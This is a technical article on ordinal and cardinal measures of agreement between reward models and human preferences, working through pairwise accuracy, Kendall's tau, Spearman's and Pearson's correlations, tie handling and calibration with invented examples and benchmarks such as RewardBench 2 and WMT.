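# Ordinal and cardinal measures of agreement between reward models and human preferences

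## What is the difference between ordinal and cardinal agreement?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human graders, because training a language model requires far more grading than people can supply. Its scores can agree with human preferences in two ways. Ordinal agreement means that, of two responses, the one people prefer gets the higher score. Cardinal agreement means that the distance between scores matches too, so that larger gaps in score go with larger gaps in quality. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that current benchmarks rely mostly on accuracy, an ordinal measure that gives the share of response pairs a reward model ranks correctly but disregards how far apart the scores are.

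### From human choices to scores

Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. The release of ChatGPT made RLHF famous. It is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems whose answers a program can check.

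The basic data are preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong, but less wrong than the other.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), gave people the simpler task of picking the best of four responses. Such judgments are noisy, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another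 about 73% of the time.

A ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than the next. Some projects do ask labellers for this, and Lambert describes five- and eight-point scales on which they can mark one response as slightly or much better than the other. But in its early work with the eight-point scale, Anthropic reduced the answers to a win or loss before training the reward model, as other projects did.

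To get from wins and losses to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depend on the difference between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for a single pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Each training step changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss.

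These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any probability or loss. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and developers can choose it for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalized the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the starting model's responses.

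The result looks cardinal, even though the input was only orderings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 between two scores means that about 95 in 100 choices would favor the higher-scoring response. The gap measures how predictable the choice is, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice.

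### Two uses of the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. The developer samples n responses to a prompt from the language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

RLHF does change the language model. Researchers call the model in training a policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses: for each prompt, some responses are likely and others rare. Training makes high-scoring responses likelier. Since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in, pushing this too far yields responses that score well without being good, a failure known as over-optimisation. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a cost on moving the policy away from its starting point. Training then maximises

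average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term is the average of log(p/q) over the trained policy's responses, where p is a response's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely gave. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

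For a given set of candidates, best-of-n depends only on which response scores highest. The average in the RLHF objective depends on the sizes of the scores, so the distances between them matter as well as their order.

### What an order leaves open

Measurement theory classifies scales by how freely their numbers can be changed. Narens (1981) defines an ordinal scale as one on which any strictly increasing transformation of a valid set of numbers is equally valid. An interval scale allows only linear transformations, which multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant and then add a constant to each. Economists call a utility measured on an interval scale cardinal.

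The ordinal information in a set of scores is whatever stays the same under every increasing transformation. For example, changing the scores 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 1,000 doesn't affect which of any two scores is higher. Cardinal information stays the same only under linear transformations, which preserve the ratios between gaps.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one dangerous, one adequate and one excellent. Their ground-truth rewards, the scores that the reward model should match, are 0, 9 and 10. The reward model scores them 9, 9.5 and 10.

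| Pair of responses | Gap in ground-truth reward | Gap in reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and adequate | 9 | 0.5 |
| Adequate and excellent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous and excellent | 10 | 1 |

The reward model ranks the responses in the correct order, so it would get a perfect score on an accuracy test. But the distances between its scores are badly wrong. The adequate response should be nine tenths of the way from the dangerous response to the excellent one, as it is in the true rewards, but the model puts it halfway. Changing the unit or zero point of the scores can't correct this.

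One policy always gives the adequate response to this prompt, while another gives either the dangerous response or the excellent one with equal probability. Both policies average 9.5 by the reward model's scores, but by the true rewards the first averages 9 and the second averages 5.

### Why gambles give distances a meaning

Economists arrived at the same coin-flip test when they asked whether utility, a number that represents how desirable a person finds an option, could express more than an order. Choices between certain outcomes reveal only which option a person ranks higher. Numbers that record only this order can't be meaningfully averaged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. An even gamble between options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even gamble between options with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising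 the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order, but the second gamble then averages 5 and ranks above the first.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, proposed solving this problem by asking people about the gambles themselves. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. If they take the coffee, they evidently place it more than halfway up from milk to tea, so the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea. Varying the odds refines the measurement. Someone who is indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 90% chance of tea, and milk otherwise, places coffee nine tenths of the way up, the same position as the adequate response in the example above.

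Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed only that a person can choose between prospects, including uncertain ones, not that the person can judge the size of a preference. They compared the older notion of utility to temperature back when people knew only that one body felt warmer than another. If a person's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, they determine a utility scale except for its unit and zero point, which are arbitrary. The choices don't make one person's unit comparable with another's.

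A policy is a gamble in this sense, because a user who sends a prompt gets one response drawn from a distribution. Whitfill and Slocum apply the theory directly. They suppose that a developer's preferences among whole language models are complete and transitive, shift without sudden jumps, and that a preference between two models stays the same when both are mixed with the same third model. Under those conditions, there is a reward function for which ranking the models by their average reward gives the developer's own ranking.

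Real preferences meet the conditions only loosely. They change over time, depend on how an interface displays the choices, and, as Lambert notes, may not be transitive in complicated settings. A single ground-truth reward is therefore an idealisation. Experimenters often treat a second reward model as the ground truth and generate the "human" labels from its scores. This gives them exact distances to check against but does not show how closely those distances match anyone's actual preferences.

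### Scores across many prompts

A developer cares about the average over many prompts, and here the permitted changes need stating more exactly. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, rank all policies alike by total expected reward if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and response y, with a single positive factor a and an offset b(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt.

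Per-prompt offsets don't affect comparisons between policies, because every policy has to answer every prompt. If all responses to one prompt gain 50 points, every policy gains the same 50 points on that prompt. The proof in the other direction uses mixtures. Under either reward function, the expected reward of a half-and-half mixture of two policies lies halfway between their own expected rewards. A transformation that turns one set of expected rewards into the other must preserve this for every mixture, and the only increasing functions that do are linear.

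Under the theorem, scores cannot be rescaled by a different factor for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show why this matters with an example of two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better on the other two prompts by 0.2 each, through tidier spelling and style. Model B wins two of the three prompts, but model A is better overall by 99.6. If all the scores on the medical prompt are divided by 1,000, the order of responses within each prompt stays the same, but model A's advantage there shrinks to 0.1 and model B comes out ahead. The order within each prompt cannot rule out such rescaling, which is the core of their proof that comparisons alone cannot in general identify the best model.

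The common factor a does not change the ranking by expected reward, but it can change the policy that RLHF trains, because RLHF also subtracts the KL penalty. Doubling every score while β stays fixed has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β.

### Stake, regret and the choice of a measure

The stake of a pair of responses is the ground-truth reward lost if someone chooses the worse one. In the three-response example, the stakes are 9 for dangerous and adequate, 1 for adequate and excellent, and 10 for dangerous and excellent, but accuracy counts all three pairs equally.

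Regret is the ground-truth reward lost by using the reward model in place of the ground truth. Suppose a developer must choose between a policy that always gives the adequate response and a risky policy that gives the excellent response 55% of the time and the dangerous one 45% of the time. The reward model gives the risky policy a slightly higher average score, 9.55 against 9.5, but the risky policy's average ground-truth reward is 5.5, against 9 for the other. A developer who trusts the reward model therefore picks the risky policy and incurs a regret of 3.5.

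A second reward model scores the same three responses 0, 10 and 9. It misorders the adequate and excellent responses, a pair with a stake of 1, so its accuracy is only two in three. But it still scores the adequate policy far above the other policy in this choice, 10 to 4.95, and the regret is zero.

An invented example shows that such reversals are possible, but it takes empirical evidence to establish how often they arise with real reward models and how much true reward they lose. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models after RLHF. Developers need to know which measure, ordinal or cardinal, better predicts how much true reward they will get from using a reward model for selection or training, and under what conditions a model that ranks well can still lead to a large loss of true reward.

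## How do pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation work?

Pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation each compare two orderings of the same responses and give a single number. We can calculate all three by hand for an example with five invented responses to one prompt.

| Response | Ground-truth reward | True rank | Reward-model score | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
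| A | 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| B | 9.9 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 5 | −0.8 | 5 |

The reward model makes one mistake: it puts C, a mediocre response, above the two good ones.

### Counting pairs

Five responses make 10 pairs. A pair is concordant if the reward model and the ground truth put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Here A–C and B–C are discordant and the other eight pairs are concordant.

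accuracy = concordant pairs / all pairs = 8/10 = 0.8

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, subtracts the discordant pairs before dividing:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6

Tau ranges from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and averages 0 for random orders. If there are no ties, every pair that isn't concordant is discordant, so tau = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 80% is therefore equivalent to a tau of 0.6. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) also note this equivalence in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*.

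The equivalence holds only when all the pairs are counted, and tests of reward models often use only some of them. On a test that included only the best and worst responses, A and E, this reward model would have an accuracy of 100%, but its tau over the full list would still be 0.6.

Tau can also be understood as a count of the swaps between neighbours that turn one ranking into the other, as Vigna (2014) describes it in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*. The reward model's order is C, A, B, D, E. Moving C down past A and then past B restores the true order, so two swaps are needed, one for each discordant pair.

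Both measures are coarse on short lists. With 10 pairs, accuracy can take only 11 values. Thompson and colleagues found this problem when they compared automatic metrics for machine translation, which score translations much as reward models score responses. Fourteen translation systems make 91 pairs, which allows 92 possible accuracies, but the 21 metrics they tested on one English–German dataset produced only 11 distinct values, and five of the metrics had the same one.

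### Spearman's correlation

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks instead of scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For each item, it multiplies the deviations from the two averages, then adds up the products and divides the sum by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

In the example both sets of ranks average 3. The deviations of A to E are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the true ranking and −1, 0, −2, 1 and 2 in the model's. The products add up to 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7, and the squared deviations add up to 10 in each ranking, so Spearman's correlation is 7/√(10 × 10) = 0.7. When there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same answer from d, the difference between an item's two ranks:

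Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7

Because the formula squares the differences, one response ranked far from its place lowers the correlation more than several ranked slightly off. A second reward model with the order B, A, C, E, D also has two discordant pairs, and therefore the same accuracy and tau. But none of its responses is more than one place off, and its Spearman's correlation is 0.8.

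The effect grows quickly with distance, as the table shows for a reward model that moves one response up a list of five and leaves the others in order.

| Places moved | Accuracy | Tau | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's tau, can be calculated from the discordant pairs, but it weights each pair by how many places apart the two responses are in the true ranking. The sum of d² is always twice the total of these distances. A and C are two places apart and B and C are one, so the sum is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. This weighting brings Spearman's correlation a little closer to a cardinal measure, but only if distance in rank is a fair guide to distance in value. Neither coefficient penalises a mistake at the top of a list more than one at the bottom, though Vigna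 and others have built versions that do.

### Ties

These formulas need repair as soon as two responses have the same score. For accuracy, a tester can exclude tied pairs, count each as half right, or count a tie as an error when only one side has it. Kendall's original coefficient, now known as tau-a, keeps tied pairs in the denominator but gives them nothing in the numerator. It equals 2 × accuracy − 1 when accuracy counts ties as half. Tau-b shrinks the denominator instead:

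tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs untied in the ground truth × pairs untied in the reward model)

The choice matters most when one of the scales is coarse. Suppose a reward model only labels responses good or bad, and it labels A, B and C good and D and E bad. Four pairs are tied and the other six are concordant.

| Measure | Original scores | Good or bad only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, excluding ties | 0.80 | 1.00 |
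| Accuracy, ties as half | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, ties as errors | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tau-a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Spearman's correlation (tied responses share their average rank) | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The crude model discards information and never ranks C below A or B, yet three of the six measures improve. Its ties replace the two wrong orderings and two right ones, A–B and D–E. The improvement is largest when ties are excluded. Giving ties half credit leaves the score unchanged here only because exactly half of the tied pairs had been ordered correctly. Under half credit, a reward model that is usually right would score lower if it tied pairs it could have ordered.

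Human ratings are often coarser than reward model scores. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) found that, on average, 55.7% of pairs of human ratings for language models' answers were ties. At that rate, a reward model with no ties in its scores could not get a tau-a above 0.44 or a tau-b above 0.67, even if it ordered every untied pair correctly.

Machine-translation researchers have worked on this problem the longest, because their main conference, WMT, ranks automatic metrics every year by agreement with human ratings. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag showed in *Ties Matter* (2023) that existing versions of tau handle ties badly and can be gamed. For example, tau-b is undefined when every score in a list is the same. If testers average over many lists and skip the undefined ones, a metric that gives constant scores wherever it would have done badly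 gets a higher average.

Their alternative treats a tie as a prediction that can be right or wrong:

accuracy with ties = (concordant pairs + pairs tied on both sides) / all pairs

A metric with decimal scores almost never produces an exact tie, so Deutsch and colleagues added a step called tie calibration. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold ε, and picks the ε that gives the metric its highest accuracy. Suppose people rate A to E as 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1. The original reward model gets six of the 10 pairs right and misses both human ties. Its scores for A and B differ by 0.4, the smallest gap in the list, so an ε of 0.45 turns that pair into a correct tie and raises accuracy to 0.7. The model still misses the other human tie, C–D, because those scores differ by 2.2, and an ε large enough to tie them would also turn correctly ordered pairs into ties.

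WMT adopted the method and still used it as the official measure for individual translations in 2025 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For the next round, WMT (2026) announced a ranking by correlation with human scores but did not specify the details.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object that this method chooses ε on the test data itself. They also argue that WMT's framework favours metrics with continuous scores. A metric that outputs only whole numbers has fewer thresholds to choose from. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) calls the method unreliable, but bases that judgment on the 2024 paper.

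Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what a constant score would achieve. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that, for English–German translation, a dummy metric that gave every translation of a passage the same score, and so predicted only ties, had an accuracy of 0.429. BLEU, a long-established metric based on overlapping words, reached 0.431, and the best metric reached only 0.542.

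### How reward model benchmarks use accuracy

Most tests of reward models are designed to avoid ties. The original RewardBench, the most widely used, gives the reward model one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. A reward model that scores responses at random gets 50% on such a test.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead sets one right response against three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts. The reward model gets credit only if it scores the right response highest. This is closer to best-of-n sampling, and the paper also compares benchmark scores with the results of using reward models for selection and training. Chance accuracy on these prompts is 25%, which leaves more room between a weak reward model and a random one.

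The right response has to win three comparisons, but its probability of doing so by chance is higher than one in eight because the comparisons aren't independent. A response that has already beaten two rivals probably has a high score, and will probably beat the third. In the running example, a test of A against C, D and E would count as a failure because C comes out on top, even though A wins two of its three pairs.

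Accuracies from the two formats are therefore not comparable. If a reward model picks the right response out of four on 70% of prompts, it ranks all three pairs correctly on those prompts and between zero and two on the rest, so its pairwise accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. The prompts are harder, but the change in format could also explain some of the drop.

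Benchmarks also differ in how they label the right answer. In the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, another benchmark, the right answer is whichever response people preferred. RewardBench 2 labels responses mainly by correctness. For its factuality prompts, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate, and for its instruction-following prompts, a program checked whether the response obeyed a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. High accuracy on these prompts means agreement with a standard of correctness, which may or may not match people's preferences.

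RewardBench 2 also has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score on these prompts depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and the rest depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gives two right answers 3.0 and 1.5 and a wrong one 1.0 orders them correctly but fails the second test, because the margin is 0.5 and the spread is 1.5. The second test is cardinal because it compares differences between scores, but it is a small part of a mostly ordinal benchmark.

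When there are several right and several wrong answers, testers can also use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, they accept every response that scores above a cutoff, lower the cutoff step by step, and plot the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. Suppose that A and B are right, C, D and E are wrong, and C scores highest, followed by A and B, then D and E. A third of the wrong answers are accepted before any right one, and both right answers are accepted before the remaining wrong ones. The curve is therefore at 0 for the first third of the horizontal axis and at 1 for the rest, so the area under it is 2/3.

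Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in four of them. The area always equals the pairwise accuracy computed only over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with ties counted as half.

### Why ordinal measures became standard

Pairwise accuracy is easy to measure because a developer who has collected preference pairs to train a reward model can hold some back and count how many the finished model orders correctly. Nobody has to judge how much better one response is than the other.

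But cheap labels can't fully explain the use of ranking measures, because machine translation researchers kept using these measures even after they had numerical scores for every translation. Annotators in that field also began by ranking up to five translations of a sentence, as Perrella and colleagues recount. WMT later moved to ratings from 0 to 100, and then to having annotators mark each error and its severity.

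Lavie and colleagues favour ranking measures because they assume the least about how scores are distributed and spare the organisers from converting scores to a common scale. Pearson's correlation, by contrast, assumes a straight-line relationship, and a few outliers can distort it. Not needing a common scale is at least as useful for reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero point and a spread that depends on training. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 1,000, or cubing them, leaves its accuracy, tau and Spearman's correlation unchanged. Malik and colleagues could therefore compare more than 100 reward models together, including general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

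Thompson and colleagues also cite earlier work holding that the main use of a translation metric is to choose the better of two systems, which depends only on their order. This argument for ordinal measures applies well to picking the best of several responses, but less well to RLHF, which averages the scores.

### Small and large mistakes cost the same

Suppose one reward model ranks the five responses perfectly except that it swaps A and B, and another swaps only B and C. Each has one discordant pair.

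| Swapped pair | Stake | Accuracy | Tau | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B and C | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Swapping two neighbours changes the order of exactly one pair. In a list of five, that lowers accuracy by 0.1 and tau by 0.2, whatever the responses are worth. Spearman's correlation falls by 0.1 whether A is swapped with B or B with C, because both pairs are one rank apart. Yet a user who gets C in place of B loses 59 times as much as one who gets B in place of A.

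Noise in the labels makes accuracy somewhat sensitive to the size of the reward difference. If the ground-truth rewards follow the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer A to B only about 52.5% of the time, so over many labels a reward model that swaps them loses just 5 percentage points of accuracy on that pair. People would prefer B to C 99.7% of the time, so swapping those two loses over 99 points. But the loss depends on how predictable the choice is, which levels off quickly as the reward difference grows. Swapping two responses whose rewards differ by 59 would lower accuracy hardly any more than swapping two whose rewards differ by 5.9.

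Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues proposed for comparing whole translation systems, has a similar limit because it measures whether a difference is real rather than how large it is. It gives partial credit according to how closely a metric's statistical confidence that one system is better matches the confidence that human ratings support. If a metric is certain about two systems that people can't separate, it gets only about half credit, even if it picks the right one.

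Dilanni and Deutsch looked for the effect in real data, using translations in which annotators had marked every error, normally with a penalty of 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. For each category of error, they built an artificial metric that detected every error in that category and no others. They then evaluated these metrics by accuracy with calibrated ties. A metric's accuracy correlated much more strongly with how common its errors were (a Spearman's correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily annotators penalised them (0.30). When they instead evaluated the metrics by correlating differences in score, the results correlated more strongly with severity (0.74) than with frequency (0.40).

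One metric scores translations without using the original text, so it can detect clumsy phrasing but cannot check whether a translation has the right meaning. On English–German translation, the same accuracy measure ranked this metric sixth out of 26, while the correlation of differences ranked it 16th.

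## How is agreement on the size of differences measured?

Cardinal measures compare a reward model's score differences with either the differences in ground-truth reward or how often people choose one response over the other. Pearson's correlation and squared error compare scores with ground-truth rewards, so they require a numerical reward for every response. Log loss, the Brier score and expected calibration error require only the preference labels that developers already collect.

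### Comparing scores with ground-truth rewards

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, but testers can also apply it to the scores themselves. In the example with responses A to E, the ground-truth rewards average 5.38 and the reward model's scores average 1.2. The products of the deviations from these averages sum to 17.15, and the squared deviations sum to 78.29 for the rewards and 7.66 for the scores. Pearson's correlation is therefore 17.15/√(78.29 × 7.66) = 0.70.

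Spearman's correlation was also 0.7, but that is a coincidence. The two measures part ways on reward models that copy the ground-truth rewards exactly except for one swap:

| Swapped pair | Stake | Accuracy | Spearman's correlation | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| B and C | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

Each swap lowers Pearson's correlation by the square of the stake divided by the sum of squared deviations, which for B and C is 5.9²/78.29 = 0.44. A swap with twice the stake therefore lowers the correlation four times as much, although a user who gets the worse response loses only twice as much.

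Pearson's correlation can also rank two reward models in the opposite order from accuracy. The dangerous, adequate and excellent responses were worth 0, 9 and 10. One reward model scored them 9, 9.5 and 10, which gives it perfect accuracy but a correlation of 0.91. The other scored them 0, 10 and 9, which puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order but gives a correlation of 0.98. In the earlier choice between policies, the first model led to a regret of 3.5 and the second to none.

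Squared error states the mismatch in units of reward. Because a reward model's unit is arbitrary, the tester first finds the positive factor a that brings the score differences as close as possible to the true ones, and then calculates

error = average over pairs of (true difference − a × score difference)²

For the scores 9, 9.5 and 10, the best factor is 10. Multiplying the three score differences by it gives 5, 5 and 10, while the true differences are 9, 1 and 10. The square root of the average squared error is 3.3, compared with 1.4 for the scores 0, 10 and 9. Using differences between responses to the same prompt removes any constant added to all of that prompt's scores.

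When the test covers every pair of responses to a single prompt, squared error adds no information beyond Pearson's correlation, ρ, because the error divided by the average squared true difference is always 1 − ρ². With many prompts, squared error becomes a separate measure because the tester has to fit one common scaling factor to all of them. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a language model was better by 100 on a medical prompt and worse by 0.2 on each of two others. A reward model that shrinks the medical difference to 0.1 would have no error if each prompt had its own factor. With one common factor, even the best fit leaves 89% of the squared differences unexplained.

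### What a correlation implies for accuracy

Pearson's correlation determines accuracy exactly if the ground-truth rewards and the scores are jointly normal. This means that both follow bell curves, as does every weighted sum of the two. Then, for pairs of responses drawn at random,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

The formulas come from geometry. For two random responses, the true difference and the score difference are also jointly normal, with mean zero and the same correlation ρ. After rescaling, they behave like the positions of a random point measured along two lines that meet at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from where the lines cross. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the two measurements have opposite signs, which happens with a probability equal to the angle divided by 180°. For ρ = 0.8, the angle is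 36.9°, so the reward model gets 20.5% of pairs wrong.

| Pearson's correlation | Accuracy | Tau | Share of squared differences unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 0.59 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 0.71 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% | 0.91 | 2% |

A reward model needs a correlation of about 0.95 to reach an accuracy of 90%. Benchmarks that include only pairs with a clear winner would show a higher accuracy for the same correlation.

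The formulas fail when the rewards have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. A few extreme responses can then dominate Pearson's correlation even though they make up a small share of the pairs. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses. One is catastrophic, with a reward of −100, and the rest have rewards that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One reward model scores the catastrophic response correctly but gives the others random scores with the same spread. A second model scores the 99 ordinary responses perfectly but gives the catastrophic one a 0.

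| Reward model | Pearson's correlation | Accuracy according to the formula | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the catastrophe | 0.99 | 95.5% | 51% |
| Misses only the catastrophe | 0.10 | 53.2% | 99% |

Heavy tails in the scores alone have a similar effect. If the rewards are normally distributed and a reward model outputs their cubes, its accuracy is 100% but its correlation with them is only 0.77.

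### Scoring predicted probabilities

Without ground-truth rewards, a tester can still check whether the sizes of the score differences predict people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model turns each difference into a probability that people will prefer one response to the other. Log loss, which training minimises, is −log p, where p is the probability given to the response that the person chose. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is (1 − p)².

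| Lead of the chosen response | Predicted probability | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.91 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Log loss has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Under log loss, a single mislabelled pair can therefore add more to a confident reward model's total than dozens of ordinary mistakes.

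With either measure, a reward model gets the best average by predicting the true frequency. If people choose a response with frequency q, the average Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from disagreement among people, and no reward model can reduce it. For a pair that splits people 73 to 27, it is 0.20. Log loss also divides into two terms, the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities and a term for disagreement. Two reward models are therefore comparable only if they are evaluated on the same pairs, since pairs on which people mostly agree lower both measures.

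Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the mismatch between predictions and frequencies. The tester sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability, and within each bin compares the average prediction with the share of pairs in which people actually chose the response:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average prediction|

The table works this out for 200 invented pairs. Within each bin, all pairs have the same score difference.

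| Predicted probability for the higher-scoring response | Pairs | Share in which people chose it | Error | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 75% | 60 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 100 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Total | 200 | 69.5% | | 0.115 |

This reward model is overconfident, and multiplying all its scores by a constant changes how overconfident it is:

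| Scores multiplied by | Predicted probabilities | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53%, 63%, 81% | 69.5% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 55%, 75%, 95% | 69.5% | 0.115 |
| 2 | 60%, 90%, 99.7% | 69.5% | 0.193 |

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor changes neither their ranking nor Pearson's correlation, but it can raise the expected calibration error (ECE). In RLHF, a change in β, the weight of the KL penalty, can offset the factor. A high ECE may therefore come from the scale of the rewards, which is easy to correct.

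A reward model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If it gives every response the same score, it always predicts a 50% chance that the first response in a pair beats the second. If the tester counts each pair in both orders, the first response wins exactly half the time, so ECE is zero. Conversely, a reward model that scores every chosen response just 0.1 above the rejected one has perfect accuracy, but it predicts only a 52.5% chance that the chosen response wins. The chosen response always wins, so ECE is 0.475.

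Each comparison must be counted in both directions because datasets usually list the chosen response first. In such a dataset, counting each comparison only as listed would make the first response win every time, and a reward model that always predicts 50% would appear to be off by 50 percentage points. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts both directions, doubling its test set.

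ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. If people choose a response 80% of the time when the prediction is 60%, and 60% of the time when it is 80%, a single bin with equal numbers of both kinds of pair shows no error. Even perfect calibration only means that the model predicts how often people choose a response, not how much the choice matters, so calibration alone is weak evidence about regret.

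### How well calibrated are recent reward models?

Published ECE figures are hard to compare because researchers bin different things and sometimes adjust the scores first. *RewardUQ* tested four methods on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found an ECE mostly below 0.10 on RewardBench. But it chose the training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data from another dataset, so the result is evidence that good calibration can largely carry over to new data, not that reward models are usually this well calibrated.

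Some of these methods train several reward models and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty. Differences between the models' arbitrary zero points would inflate that spread, so the researchers added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a different kind of data, users' reactions in real conversations with chatbots. They used a language model to sort these reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model predicts a probability for each level, and its score is the average of the levels weighted by these probabilities. Training uses only the order of the levels, but the average treats the steps between them as equal.

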